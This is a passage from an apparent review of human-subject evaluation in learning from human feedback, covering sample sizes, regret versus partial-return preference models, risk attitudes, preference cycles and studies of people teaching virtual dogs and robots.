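Fatigue is hard to separate from other changes. In the usual training loop, participants see poor behaviour at the beginning and better behaviour later. If their answers become less consistent, they may be tired, or the clips may have become harder to compare. A researcher who records the behaviour in advance can shuffle early and late clips so that both appear throughout the session. Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured fatigue in reinforcement learning from feedback, but they cite survey research in which people responded very differently towards the end.

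Random ordering also helps with contrast effects, in which one item changes how people see the next. For example, a clumsy walk may look impressive after three falls. If every participant sees the clips in a different order, these effects tend to average out across the group, and the researcher can check whether the previous clip predicts the current answer. Answers can also change for other reasons, such as people forming preferences as they go along, and shuffling cannot fix this.

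A misunderstanding is more dangerous than random errors because many participants may share it. Researchers have dealt with misunderstandings by running studies in person, writing detailed guidelines or answering questions by chat. Guidelines generally improve the data, but Kaufmann and colleagues warn that the examples in them can anchor later judgements. If every example of good walking is fast, participants may learn to reward speed. This would be a particular problem in a test of a human model, because part of the preference would have come from the instructions.

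### How many people to recruit

Suppose a researcher expects people to prefer a new system in 58% of comparisons, about the win rate that Suh and colleagues found for their better assistant. The usual standard is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when people have no preference, and an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it really is 58%. The second figure is the study's power. A standard approximation for the number of independent judgements is

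n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.58 × 0.42)) / (0.58 − 0.5))² ≈ 304

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Halving the expected advantage roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed, so detecting a 54% win rate would take over 1,200.

These judgements have to be independent, but answers from the same person usually resemble each other. If each person gives m judgements with a correlation of ρ (rho) between them, the researcher should multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five judgements each and a correlation of 0.1, this is 1.4, which brings the total to about 425. The table shows what happens with other numbers of judgements per person:

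| Judgements per person | Total judgements | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 5 | 425 | 85 |
| 20 | 880 | 44 |
| 100 | 3,300 | 33 |

Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people a study needs, but only up to a point. With a correlation of 0.1, a study with fewer than about 30 people could not reliably detect a 58% preference, however many questions it asked. The studies Kaufmann and colleagues surveyed generally used fewer than 20 raters, in line with Muslimani and Taylor's count. Studies of that size can detect large differences but will often miss a 58% preference. The correlation of 0.1 is only an assumption, so a researcher should estimate it from a pilot study or earlier data.

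An evaluation can need far fewer than 304 answers if the researcher asks about a case where the models strongly disagree. In the example about clip endings, one model predicts that 73% of people will choose the first clip and the other predicts 35%. About a dozen independent answers are enough to reject the first prediction with 80% power if the second is right. A researcher who didn't want to assume that β is 1 could test whether the true share is below 50%, which would take about 85 answers if that share is 35%.

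### What existing studies report

The review by Sperrle and colleagues is the most detailed account of how researchers run human-centred evaluations, though it covers work outside reinforcement learning. It includes 71 experiments from 67 papers published between 2012 and 2020. Of these papers, 90% reported qualitative results, such as comments from interviews (a later passage in the review says 86%), and 37% reported quantitative human-centred measurements.

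The median experiment had six participants, which can be enough to find out that a button is confusing or that experts don't believe an explanation, but not to measure a preference. If six people each chose once between two systems, only a unanimous choice would be significant at the 5% level. These studies are also among the more careful in the field, because the review excluded papers that had no evaluation with users.

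Many of the studies would be difficult to repeat. About 35% did not report how participants were trained, and Sperrle and colleagues could not tell from some papers who had taken part or what the study was meant to measure. Some papers presented trust as a reason for building a system but included no test of trust.

Sperrle and colleagues offer a seven-part checklist for planning a study. It covers the research questions, the type of study and analysis, the tasks and dataset, data collection and privacy, ethical clearance, participants, and reproducibility. Two of its questions are whether participants need training and how the researcher will check that they understand the task. Sperrle and colleagues also provide a form for reporting details such as session length and participants' expertise.

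The checklist would be a good start for a study of learning from feedback, but it needs a question about how many participants are necessary and another about the human model. A researcher could currently complete every item without writing down how the system assumes people choose.

### Existing data from real raters

Researchers can sometimes use existing data instead of recruiting new participants. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind these methods, highlights PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries and responses from 21 language models. PRISM records participants' backgrounds, so a researcher could fit a human model to one group and test how well it predicts another. HelpSteer3 (2025) is a newer dataset of human preferences about helpfulness. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) uses it, alongside older datasets, to compare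 human preferences with ones generated by language models.

Robotics offers less evidence from real people. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reused human labels that were released in 2023 with *Preference Transformer* and *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. Two of these datasets have 500 pairs and the others have 100. The labels come from experts following set criteria, not from ordinary users. When several papers reuse these labels, they can appear to provide separate evidence from people even though they all depend on the same few raters.

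An existing dataset is useful for comparing predictions on unseen answers, the sixth step of the design. It cannot replace the earlier steps, because researchers can no longer assign the raters a goal or check what they understood. It also lacks measures of effort unless the original team recorded them.

### Costs and objections

The judgements themselves can cost little. Collecting 425 comparisons of short written responses would cost about $130 at Dubois and colleagues' rate of about $300 per 1,000. Comparisons for robot training take longer, as Muslimani and Taylor's sessions showed. Training a separate policy for each participant would add computing costs.

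Crowdworkers are often criticised because they earn more by working faster. They may also be distracted, although Kaufmann and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether distraction harms data in online surveys. Companies that supply these workers often screen them with test questions, which can catch people who click at random but can also remove people who honestly disagree with the researchers. In one language study that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, the researchers agreed with freelance raters on 38% of sentiment judgements and 46% of summary judgements. On a small subset of the tasks, the researchers agreed with each other only 60% of the time. When agreement is this low, it makes little sense to reject raters for giving a different answer. Screening on obvious questions, such as whether a robot fell over, would be safer.

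Another objection is that studies with people are hard to repeat. Participants differ and the system may adapt to each of them, so two teams that follow the same procedure may test different systems. But a second study only needs to find a similar effect in a new group, not reproduce every answer. This is possible if the first team publishes its instructions, questions and individual answers. Sperrle and colleagues also want researchers to value replication studies more, which would give teams a reason to do this work.

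Ethics review takes time, and some of the most informative experiments are uncomfortable or risky. Researchers have to tire people out to measure fatigue, for example, and can only test whether users notice a bad recommendation by giving them one. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* stresses that practitioners are responsible for the health, safety and well-being of the people who interact with their systems. Researchers can lower the risk by using invented situations, as Bean and colleagues did with their medical scenarios, but people may behave differently when they are really ill.

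The best way to reduce the number of judgements needed is to follow Bignold and colleagues' advice and simulate first, then test only the remaining methods with participants. Comparing ten methods means 45 pairs, or about 19,000 judgements at 425 per pair. If simulation narrows the ten methods to three, the three remaining pairs need about 1,275 judgements.

This works only if the simulation doesn't reject a method that people would have liked, as Merker and colleagues' simulation might have done with explanations. As a precaution, the human study can include a method that did badly in simulation. Four methods make six pairs and need about 2,550 judgements, twice as many as three methods need, but the results give the researcher some evidence about whether the simulation can be trusted to choose methods.

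## Tests of how people compare two behaviours

The usual model of human preferences assumes that people compare segments of behaviour by their summed reward. Researchers call this sum the partial return, because it covers only part of the task. It leaves out how good or bad the situation was when the segment began and what is likely to happen after it ends.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare segments of behaviour by regret, the reward lost by not making the best available decisions, rather than by partial return, the total reward within a segment. They tested both models on real people's answers. In one of their illustrations, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return, because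 the scrape reduces the reward and the crash hasn't happened, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

### Partial return and regret

Both models use the Boltzmann formula and differ only in what they put into it. With partial return, it is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

where R(A) is the sum of the rewards in segment A. With regret, it is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(regret(B) − regret(A))))

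If nothing in the task depends on chance, a segment's regret is

regret(A) = V(start) − (R(A) + V(end))

Here V(start) is the most reward anyone could collect from the segment's first position until the task ends, and V(end) is the same quantity calculated from its last position.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, illustrate the difference with a delivery van that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the van starts ten moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 10 = 40. In segment A, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects a coin, which it can do only once. In segment B, it makes three moves towards the destination.

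| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 13 | 7 |
| Best total from there | 37 | 43 |
| Regret | 40 − (−2 + 37) = 5 | 40 − (−3 + 43) = 0 |

Segment A's regret of 5 is the penalty for six wasted moves, three out and three back, minus the coin's reward. With β = 1, the partial return model predicts people will choose A 73% of the time, and the regret model predicts they will choose B 99.3% of the time.

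The models would agree if both segments began at the same place and continued until the task was over, because no future reward would be left to count. They disagree here because the segments stop partway through.

### What participants chose

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants learned a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Its rewards were similar to those in the example, but it also had roadblocks, sheep, and brick roads that carried a higher penalty. Players who hit a sheep lost 50 points, and the game ended.

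Knox and colleagues described the rewards as dollar amounts and told participants to maximise the van's profit, so that everyone had the same goal. Participants drove the van on practice maps that taught one or two rules at a time, then played twice on the map used in the test. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagreed.

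They tested each model on answers it had not seen, using the loss from reward-model training. They also fitted the scale of the rewards separately for each model, which has the same effect as fitting β.

| Model | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Adjustable weights | 0.548 |

Regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but neither predicted them very well. Regret's penalty was the same as that of a model that gave every chosen segment a probability of about 56%, compared with 54% for partial return. The pairs used may be partly responsible, since people's choices would have been easier to predict if the better segment in each pair had been more obvious.

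The last model in the table could give different weights to partial return and the values of the starting and final positions. With the weight on partial return set to 1, the best weights were 0.94 for the final position and −0.53 for the starting position, whereas regret requires 1 and −1. People therefore cared about where the van ended up almost as much as the points it earned, but only partly allowed for a bad start.

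Knox and colleagues also grouped pairs of segments by their difference in partial return. If people judged only by partial return, the van's start and end positions would not affect their choices within a group. In the two groups with enough data to test, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is stronger evidence against partial return than the small difference in penalties.

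Like Christiano and colleagues, Knox and colleagues allowed for random answers in the models. They fitted the rate of these answers to the data for all three models, but none of the predictions improved.

This is a direct test of a human model because the experimenters knew the participants' assigned goal and could compare each model's predictions with what people chose.

However, the results describe a selected group. Knox and colleagues removed 58 people who did badly on a quiz about the rules. They removed another 35, or 41% of those who had passed, for preferring a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. Both models treat that choice as extremely unlikely, so removing these people probably made both look more accurate than they would be for an unselected group. It is less clear that the removal favoured one model over the other.

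### The policies learned from the answers

Knox and colleagues then used each model to learn a reward function from the participants' answers, and calculated the best policy for each function. They scored these policies using the rewards they had taught the participants, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1.

The regret model was the better model of people, and its advantage was largest when feedback was scarce. With between about 18 and 90 answers, it produced policies that scored above 0.9 more often than the other model did. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced policies that scored above 0.9, though the regret model's were almost always slightly better.

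The partial return model did this well only because Knox and colleagues had added pairs in which one segment reached the end of the game early, and had assumed that a finished game earns no further reward. Without those pairs, the partial return model's policy scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while the regret model's scored 0.999.

In the coin example, if each move earned 1 point instead of costing 1, the partial returns would be 4 for segment A and 3 for segment B. The difference would still be 1, so the partial return model would predict the same answers. When all segments have the same number of moves, fitting this model to people's choices cannot show whether moving is good or bad. If the system wrongly learns a positive reward for moving, the best policy under that reward is to drive around forever and never deliver anything.

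Regret doesn't have this problem, because changing the reward for moving also changes which decisions are best. But regret is harder to calculate, because the learner has to estimate the best possible future reward while it is still working out what the rewards are. This was feasible on a small grid with six reward features, but would be much harder for a robot learning to do a backflip.

The regret model also assumes that people know what the best decisions are. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a model without this assumption, in which people judge a segment by its reward plus the value they believe its final position has. Someone who wants the van to reach its destination might then prefer a segment that leads towards a blocked road, because they wrongly think the road is open. Knox and colleagues' participants had practised on the map, so they probably had fewer mistaken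 beliefs than people judging an unfamiliar system.

Participants also weren't asked whether they liked the resulting policies. Scoring the policies with the taught rewards is reasonable if participants accepted the assigned goal, but they received a flat $5 and had no financial reason to stick to it.

### Why partial return often works anyway

Methods that assume people judge by partial return have trained many successful systems. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of how this could happen even if people judge by regret instead. The learner fits a score to each action so that the totals explain people's choices. If those choices follow regret, the best-fitting scores are the negatives of each action's regret, so the best action in any position scores 0 and worse actions score less.

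In segment A, for example, the two ordinary moves away from the destination would score −2 each, and the move that collects the coin would score −1. In segment B, every move would score 0. A policy that maximises these scores avoids mistakes, so it behaves as people wanted even though the learning method assumes the wrong meaning for the scores.

This works reliably only if the best action in every position scores exactly 0, and scores estimated from limited data will be slightly off. If some are a little too high, the policy may loop forever to collect them, and if they are too low, it may end the task too soon. Knox and colleagues demonstrated these effects with scripted raters that followed regret, so the experiments don't show how often they would occur with people. But the argument still means that a successful policy is weak evidence for the human model used to train it.

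For language models, assuming that people compare responses by reward usually leads to the same training method as assuming that they compare them by regret. The learner typically gives each complete response a single score, and the calculation is the same whether that score is interpreted as a reward or as the negative of regret.

The choice could also matter when raters judge one part of a long conversation. A clarifying question may be useless on its own but make the next answer much better. A rater who considers only what the user has gained so far would rate it poorly, while a rater who judges decisions might prefer it. The delivery experiment suggests that people take account of what comes next, but moving a van on a grid is very different from having a conversation.

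### Attitudes to risk

The delivery van always went where its driver sent it, so the experiment couldn't show how people judge decisions whose outcomes depend on luck. In tasks that involve chance, regret measures each decision by its average outcome. By that measure, buying a lottery ticket for more than its average winnings is a mistake even if the ticket wins, whereas partial return would count the win in favour of buying it.

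People may not judge risky decisions by their average outcome either. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 30 people to imagine approaching a yellow traffic light while returning a rental car. They would get a $500 ticket if they accelerated and the light turned red, but stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red either 95% or 5% of the time. Some questions stated the probability, some described what had happened to earlier drivers, and others gave no information about it.

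More people chose to stop than to accelerate, even when the light rarely turned red and accelerating had the higher average reward. The Boltzmann model applied to average reward cannot explain this, because for any positive β it predicts that more people will accelerate.

Kwon and colleagues instead used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both rewards and probabilities. Losses can count for more than equal gains, and people treat a probability p as though it were

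w(p) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)^(1/k)

where k is between 0 and 1. The model then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If k is 0.6, a driver treats a 5% chance of a ticket as about 15%. Suppose the late fee is $50. Accelerating costs $25 on average, but to this driver it seems to cost about $73, so stopping looks better.

A learner that assumed people judge by average cost would wrongly infer from this choice that the driver minds a ticket as much as losing over $1,000, because a 5% chance of losing $1,000 costs only $50 on average. The learner would then be too cautious even when its risk estimates were exact.

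The study is suggestive, but people may have stopped for reasons other than money, such as not wanting to cause an accident. Those who had no information about the probability may also have had good reason to be careful. Kwon and colleagues asked the untimed questions after the timed ones, so practice could have affected the answers. Most importantly for feedback, participants chose what they would do themselves, and people may judge a system's risks differently from their own.

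Kwon and colleagues also had people stack cups with a robot arm that tried to predict which cup they would take. People worked more efficiently with a robot that modelled them as avoiding risks, and preferred it to one that modelled them as choosing by average reward. Modelling attitudes to risk can therefore improve how a robot works with people, although this experiment didn't test how people compare two behaviours.

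### Consistency across several comparisons

Partial return and regret both give every segment a single number, so how often people choose one segment over another in some pairs limits what a model can predict for other pairs. If people choose segment A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 scores A 1 point above B and B 1 point above C. It must then predict that people choose A over C 88% of the time.

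People could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can represent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) suggests that cycles occur when different qualities matter most in different comparisons. For example, suppose answer A is short but has two errors, B is longer and has one, and C is longest and has none. A rater who prefers shorter answers and overlooks a difference of one error would choose A over B and B over C. The same rater might choose C over A because a difference of two errors is too big to ignore.

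*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes cyclic patterns as common in feedback from varied groups of people, citing earlier research, including a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky. But a cycle in a group's answers doesn't show that any individual is inconsistent. Suppose three raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA, and CAB. A majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each rater's ranking is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a cycle must exist whenever no response beats all the others in majority votes.

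Cycles can also come from random mistakes. If a rater follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, about 13% of triples will form a cycle by chance when the three options are spaced 1 point apart, and 25% will when the options are equally good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of preference data, reports that cycles typically appear among similar prompts and responses. Random mistakes would help explain this pattern.

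The project corrects or gives less weight to cyclic answers that contradict its trusted reward model. This may improve training, but makes the data a poor test of whether people's preferences form cycles. A fair test would need the original answers, with the same rater judging all three pairs of behaviours several times.

Having people repeat comparisons helps estimate how much inconsistency to expect from mistakes alone. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video-generating models, one annotator judged 750 pairs of videos twice and gave the same answer 89.7% of the time. If the annotator was equally reliable on every pair and didn't remember earlier answers, they chose the video they actually favoured about 95% of the time. Random mistakes would then produce cycles (choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A) in about 5% of sets of three videos. A much higher rate would be evidence that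 a single score for each video can't explain the annotator's preferences.

Reliability probably varies between pairs, though. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a person, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days. They were less consistent when they had originally preferred a response only slightly, as the Boltzmann model predicts for options of similar value. The researchers therefore tested their models only on strong preferences, which makes the benchmark more reliable but leaves out the close comparisons where cycles are most likely.

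## Tests of how people communicate through feedback

Summed reward and regret are both models of a person judging behaviour, but someone giving feedback may be trying to teach instead. A parent applauds a toddler's first wobbly steps because they show progress, and wouldn't applaud the same steps from a ten-year-old.

Methods that learn from praise and criticism often make two assumptions that ignore that people use feedback to teach. The first is that feedback depends only on the behaviour shown, so the same action always earns the same response. The second is that praise is a reward the learner should maximise. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly by asking people to train virtual dogs.

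### The same step from three dogs

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to teach a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. Some had a "bad" dog, which walked straight through the green squares. Others had an "alright" dog, which avoided them but took a detour, or a "good" dog, which took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved this way for two rounds, and then all of them took the detour in the third.

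Participants responded to every step using a slider from −50 to 50 with labels such as scolding, praise and treats. The key response was to the first step of the third round, which was the same for all three dogs.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback follows an action's advantage:

advantage = value of the action − average value of what the learner usually does

Regret could never make the detour look good, but advantage can, because it compares an action with the learner's own habits. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest route is worth 8 points, the detour 6 and the route through the green squares 2:

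| Dog's usual behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Average feedback in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (through the green) | 6 − 2 = 4 | 9.8 |
| Alright (detour) | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 |
| Good (shortest route) | 6 − 8 = −2 | −10.8 |

On average, people praised the step if their dog had been bad and criticised it otherwise. The feedback given to the bad dog differed significantly from that given to each of the other two, which is good evidence against the first assumption. Fatigue could explain why people in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it couldn't easily explain why one group praised the same step that another criticised.

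The results fit the advantage formula less well. The formula predicts feedback of about 0 for the alright dog, which did what it always did, but that dog got the harshest average response, though not significantly harsher than the good dog's. People who want a dog to find the shortest route have a good reason to criticise a detour it keeps repeating.

### How praise can make a robot worse

A method that treats feedback as a fixed reward can fail when people change their standards. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with TAMER, an earlier method that learns to predict the feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. They wanted a small wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder.

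The trainer first gave the robot a rapid burst of rewards for staying near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it drove forward.

Suppose the burst had taught the robot to expect 10 points for staying, and it expected 5 for driving forward. If the trainer then gave a single point for staying, TAMER would lower its estimate of what staying is worth. Once that estimate fell below 5, the robot would drive forward. People naturally praise a learner less once it has mastered something, so this could happen often.

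MacGlashan and colleagues' own method, COACH, uses feedback to make the latest behaviour more or less likely, so any praise for staying strengthens that behaviour. COACH learned five behaviours on the robot in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simplest. But the trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used the teaching strategies that COACH supports. COACH's mathematical guarantee of steady improvement also assumes that feedback matches the value or advantage of an action, an assumption the dog experiment only partly supports.

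Comparisons may be less vulnerable than ratings to changes in a rater's standards. A rater who sees two clips from the same stage of training judges both by the same standard. But a rating of 4 out of 5 given in the first hour may mean something different from a 4 given in the tenth, and a reward model that learns from both will treat them as equal.

### The dog that never gets home

The second assumption, that praise is a reward to maximise, can fail even if people's standards never change. Suppose a dog is four steps from its house. Its owner gives it 1 point for each step towards the house and nothing for a step away, and the exercise ends when the dog goes in. Walking straight home earns 4 points. If the dog instead steps forward and back repeatedly, it never gets home but earns 50 points in 100 steps.

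The owner's feedback is clear if the learner treats it as information about which steps are correct, and fails only if the learner tries to collect as many points as possible. The owner could fix this by taking away a point for each step back, or by rewarding only the dog's arrival.

The result also depends on how much the learner values future rewards. Reinforcement-learning methods usually discount a reward that arrives n steps later by multiplying it by γⁿ. When the dog is one step from the house, going in earns 1 point immediately. Stepping back, coming forward again and then going in earns γ + γ². This is more than 1 if γ is above about 0.62, so the dog stays outside. If γ is lower, it goes home.

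Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used these cycles to study how people teach. If people think of praise as a reward that the learner will maximise, they should avoid creating cycles that give a net positive reward, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them.

In the first experiment, participants watched 24 dogs each take one step on a small grid, where a path led to a house and the other squares were garden. Participants responded to each step with anything from a mild shock to a few treats. They also said which mixtures of punishment and reward they thought a dog would prefer to no feedback. Ho and colleagues used these judgements to assess cycles that included punishments, and found that 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one cycle that a dog would want to repeat.

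A second group of 80 people used a scale with either only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, or only verbal feedback, such as scolding and praise. On the physical scale, 36 of 40 people created a cycle, as did 35 of 40 on the verbal one. People therefore seem to use physical feedback much as they use verbal feedback.

In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the theory predicted, but another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. This second group may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. A learner that treated their rewards as marks for correct steps would have misunderstood them too.

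People also became less generous as a dog improved. Ho and colleagues programmed one dog to learn the task over several simulated days, regardless of the feedback it received, and then to walk a six-step loop along the path and back through the garden. Total feedback for the loop was still clearly positive after two days of perfect performance, but after seven it was no longer significantly above zero. Even then, people rewarded the correct steps along the path, so shorter loops with a positive total could have remained.

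The most direct test used programs that really learned. Across three studies, 540 people each trained one of six programs, which appeared as a dog or a child, to stay on a path and go into a house. Two programs inferred which actions the teacher considered correct, and people taught them the whole task. The other four maximised reward and generally learned to stay on the path, but people often couldn't get them to go into the house. Of these four, the programs that were best at maximising reward were the hardest to teach.

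A simulated teacher that gave a large reward for arriving and punished mistakes was able to teach all six programs the task within the time allowed. Real participants kept praising the steps along the way, and there was no sign that they cut back more when a program exploited the praise. They had only ten short sessions, so people with longer experience of a program might have changed their approach.

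People may teach this way partly because it works on other people. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people respond to punishment by working out what the punisher means to tell them. Participants expected a harmless punishment that conveyed a message to be as effective as a harmful one.

### What people assume about a learner's memory and foresight

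In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reasoned that people should be best at teaching the kind of learner they imagine they have. They recruited 791 people to train virtual dogs that differed in foresight (the γ of the earlier example) and learning rate (α, or alpha). The learning rate sets how far new feedback replaces what the dog already believes. With α = 0.9, the new estimate is 90% latest experience and 10% old belief.

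Each dog started next to a door at one end of a row of four squares. Participants had to teach it to head for the door from every square. Because it started so close to the door, they first had to coax it away and then undo that lesson. They had 40 steps per dog, and half of the participants could see how each possible response would change the dog's preferences before choosing one.

| Type of dog | Success when people saw the effect in advance | Success when they didn't |
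|---|---|---|
| No foresight (γ = 0) | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Adds up all feedback on each action | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Averages all feedback on each action | 26.7% | 26.3% |

The first four dogs all had a learning rate of 0.9, so the differences between them come from foresight alone. People did about twice as well with a dog that had no foresight as with one that looked far ahead. This is consistent with the example of the dog that never gets home, which stays out of the house only because it looks ahead.

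There is less evidence for the conclusion about learning rate. Chuang and colleagues say that people prefer a learner that updates quickly, but they didn't vary α among the first four dogs. The last dog provides an indirect comparison. Like the first dog, it has no foresight, but each new response changes its average less than the one before. People succeeded with it about half as often as with the first dog.

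Some dogs may also have been harder to teach, regardless of what people assumed. Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher needs the same number of steps for every dog, about 11 on average in this task. But the proof allows rewards of any size, while participants could only give rewards between −1 and 1. That limit makes it harder to reverse a lesson for a dog that remembers all its past feedback.

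Ho and colleagues found that people were best at teaching programs that treat feedback as information about which actions are correct. The last two dogs in the table are versions of that kind of program, yet people did poorly with them. The task could explain this apparent conflict. In Chuang and colleagues' task, a teacher has to praise the dog for walking away from home, which misleads it about the final goal. A short-sighted dog that soon forgets is easier to mislead and then correct.

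### Teaching in words

Sliders and buttons limit what a teacher can communicate. To see what people do without that limit, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, put 208 people into 104 pairs. One person steered a robot for eight seconds at a time, collecting coloured shapes without knowing their values. The other could see the values and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds.

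The team sorted the messages into three kinds. Evaluative feedback, such as "good job", appeared in 63% of rounds. Descriptive feedback, such as "yellow is bad", appeared in 34%, and imperative feedback, in which the teacher said what the learner should have done, appeared in 6%. The figures add up to more than 100% because teachers sometimes combined different kinds. Imperatives were probably rare because describing a valuable shape is easier than spelling out the best route.

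Teachers used more description at the beginning and more evaluation as their partners improved. When learners did badly in the sixth round, teachers went back to describing. Their feedback therefore depended on how much they thought the learner still needed to know, much as the dog trainers' feedback depended on the dog's past behaviour. A system that recorded only approval and disapproval would miss much of the most useful information while it still had the most to learn.

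A teacher's choice of words may also depend on how much the learner will have to do alone. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) give the example of a guide teaching someone to pick mushrooms. If the guide will be there for every choice, "pick the spotted red one" is the most helpful instruction. If the learner will later go out alone, explaining which features make a mushroom good or bad is more helpful. Their model of a speaker who reasons this way predicted what people said in an online experiment.

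If people choose their words in this way, the learner can infer more than the words literally mean. If a guide preparing someone for months of foraging mentions only green mushrooms, colour is probably the most important thing to know. But this inference would be wrong if the guide mentioned green mushrooms only because they were looking at one.

### Why it can be safer to take a teacher literally

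Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied how serious this kind of mistake can be. In their example, a robot is trying to find out whether walking on the grass in a park is allowed. It already knows that walking on the pavement is fine, and it watches a person walk across the park.

If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, because she just wants to get across. A pedagogic person always walks on the grass, to teach the robot that it is allowed. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 50% chance that grass is allowed, and then sees the person take the pavement.

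- A robot that assumes she is literal lowers its estimate to 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1), or about 33%.
- A robot that assumes she is teaching lowers it to 0%, because a teacher would have used the grass if she could.

If the person wasn't teaching and grass is allowed, the second robot is now certain that grass is forbidden, which is false. The first robot is just less confident than it could have been if she was in fact teaching.

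Milli and Dragan proved a general version of this for any task in which the person and the robot share the same goal. From best to worst, the four combinations are:

1. The person teaches and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person teaches and the robot assumes literal behaviour.
3. The person is literal and the robot assumes so.
4. The person is literal and the robot assumes teaching.

Neighbouring combinations can tie. The first is at least as good as the second, and the third at least as good as the fourth, because a robot does best when its assumption is correct. The second is at least as good as the third because the teaching person chooses her behaviour to help a literal robot. Wrongly assuming that people teach is therefore riskier than wrongly assuming that they don't. The proof requires that the teacher helps the literal robot at least as much as an ordinary person would, and that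 the robot responds perfectly to the kind of person it assumes.

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on demonstrations from an earlier experiment by Ho and others, in which 60 people crossed a grid where some colours of tile lost them points. Some participants simply did the task, while others knew that a learner would watch and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. The robot had to infer from each demonstration which colours were dangerous.

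A robot that assumed people were teaching did significantly worse with literal people than a literal robot did with people who were teaching, as the proof predicted. More surprisingly, the literal robot was also slightly more accurate than the other robot when people were teaching. That difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that assuming teaching brought no visible benefit even when people did teach.

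When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with a scripted teacher that followed the robot's own model of teaching, the robot that assumed it was being taught did better than the literal one, so a simulated test alone would have suggested the opposite conclusion. The scripted teacher was much more realistic than most scripted raters, because its model came from cognitive science and its settings matched the same participants' demonstrations.

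Part of the explanation is that not everyone asked to teach does so as the model assumes. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But 90% would still have been higher than the literal robot's accuracy, so people must have departed from the model in other ways as well.

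A more accurate model of people didn't help the robot either. A blend of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted the demonstrations far better than either model alone, but a robot using it was no better at identifying the dangerous tiles. Predicting behaviour from a known goal is a different problem from inferring the goal from behaviour. For example, a model might gain most of its accuracy by predicting how people loop around safe tiles, but still lead the robot to misinterpret the one step that reveals which tile is dangerous. This is another reason to check what a learner infers with each human model, as Knox and colleagues did.

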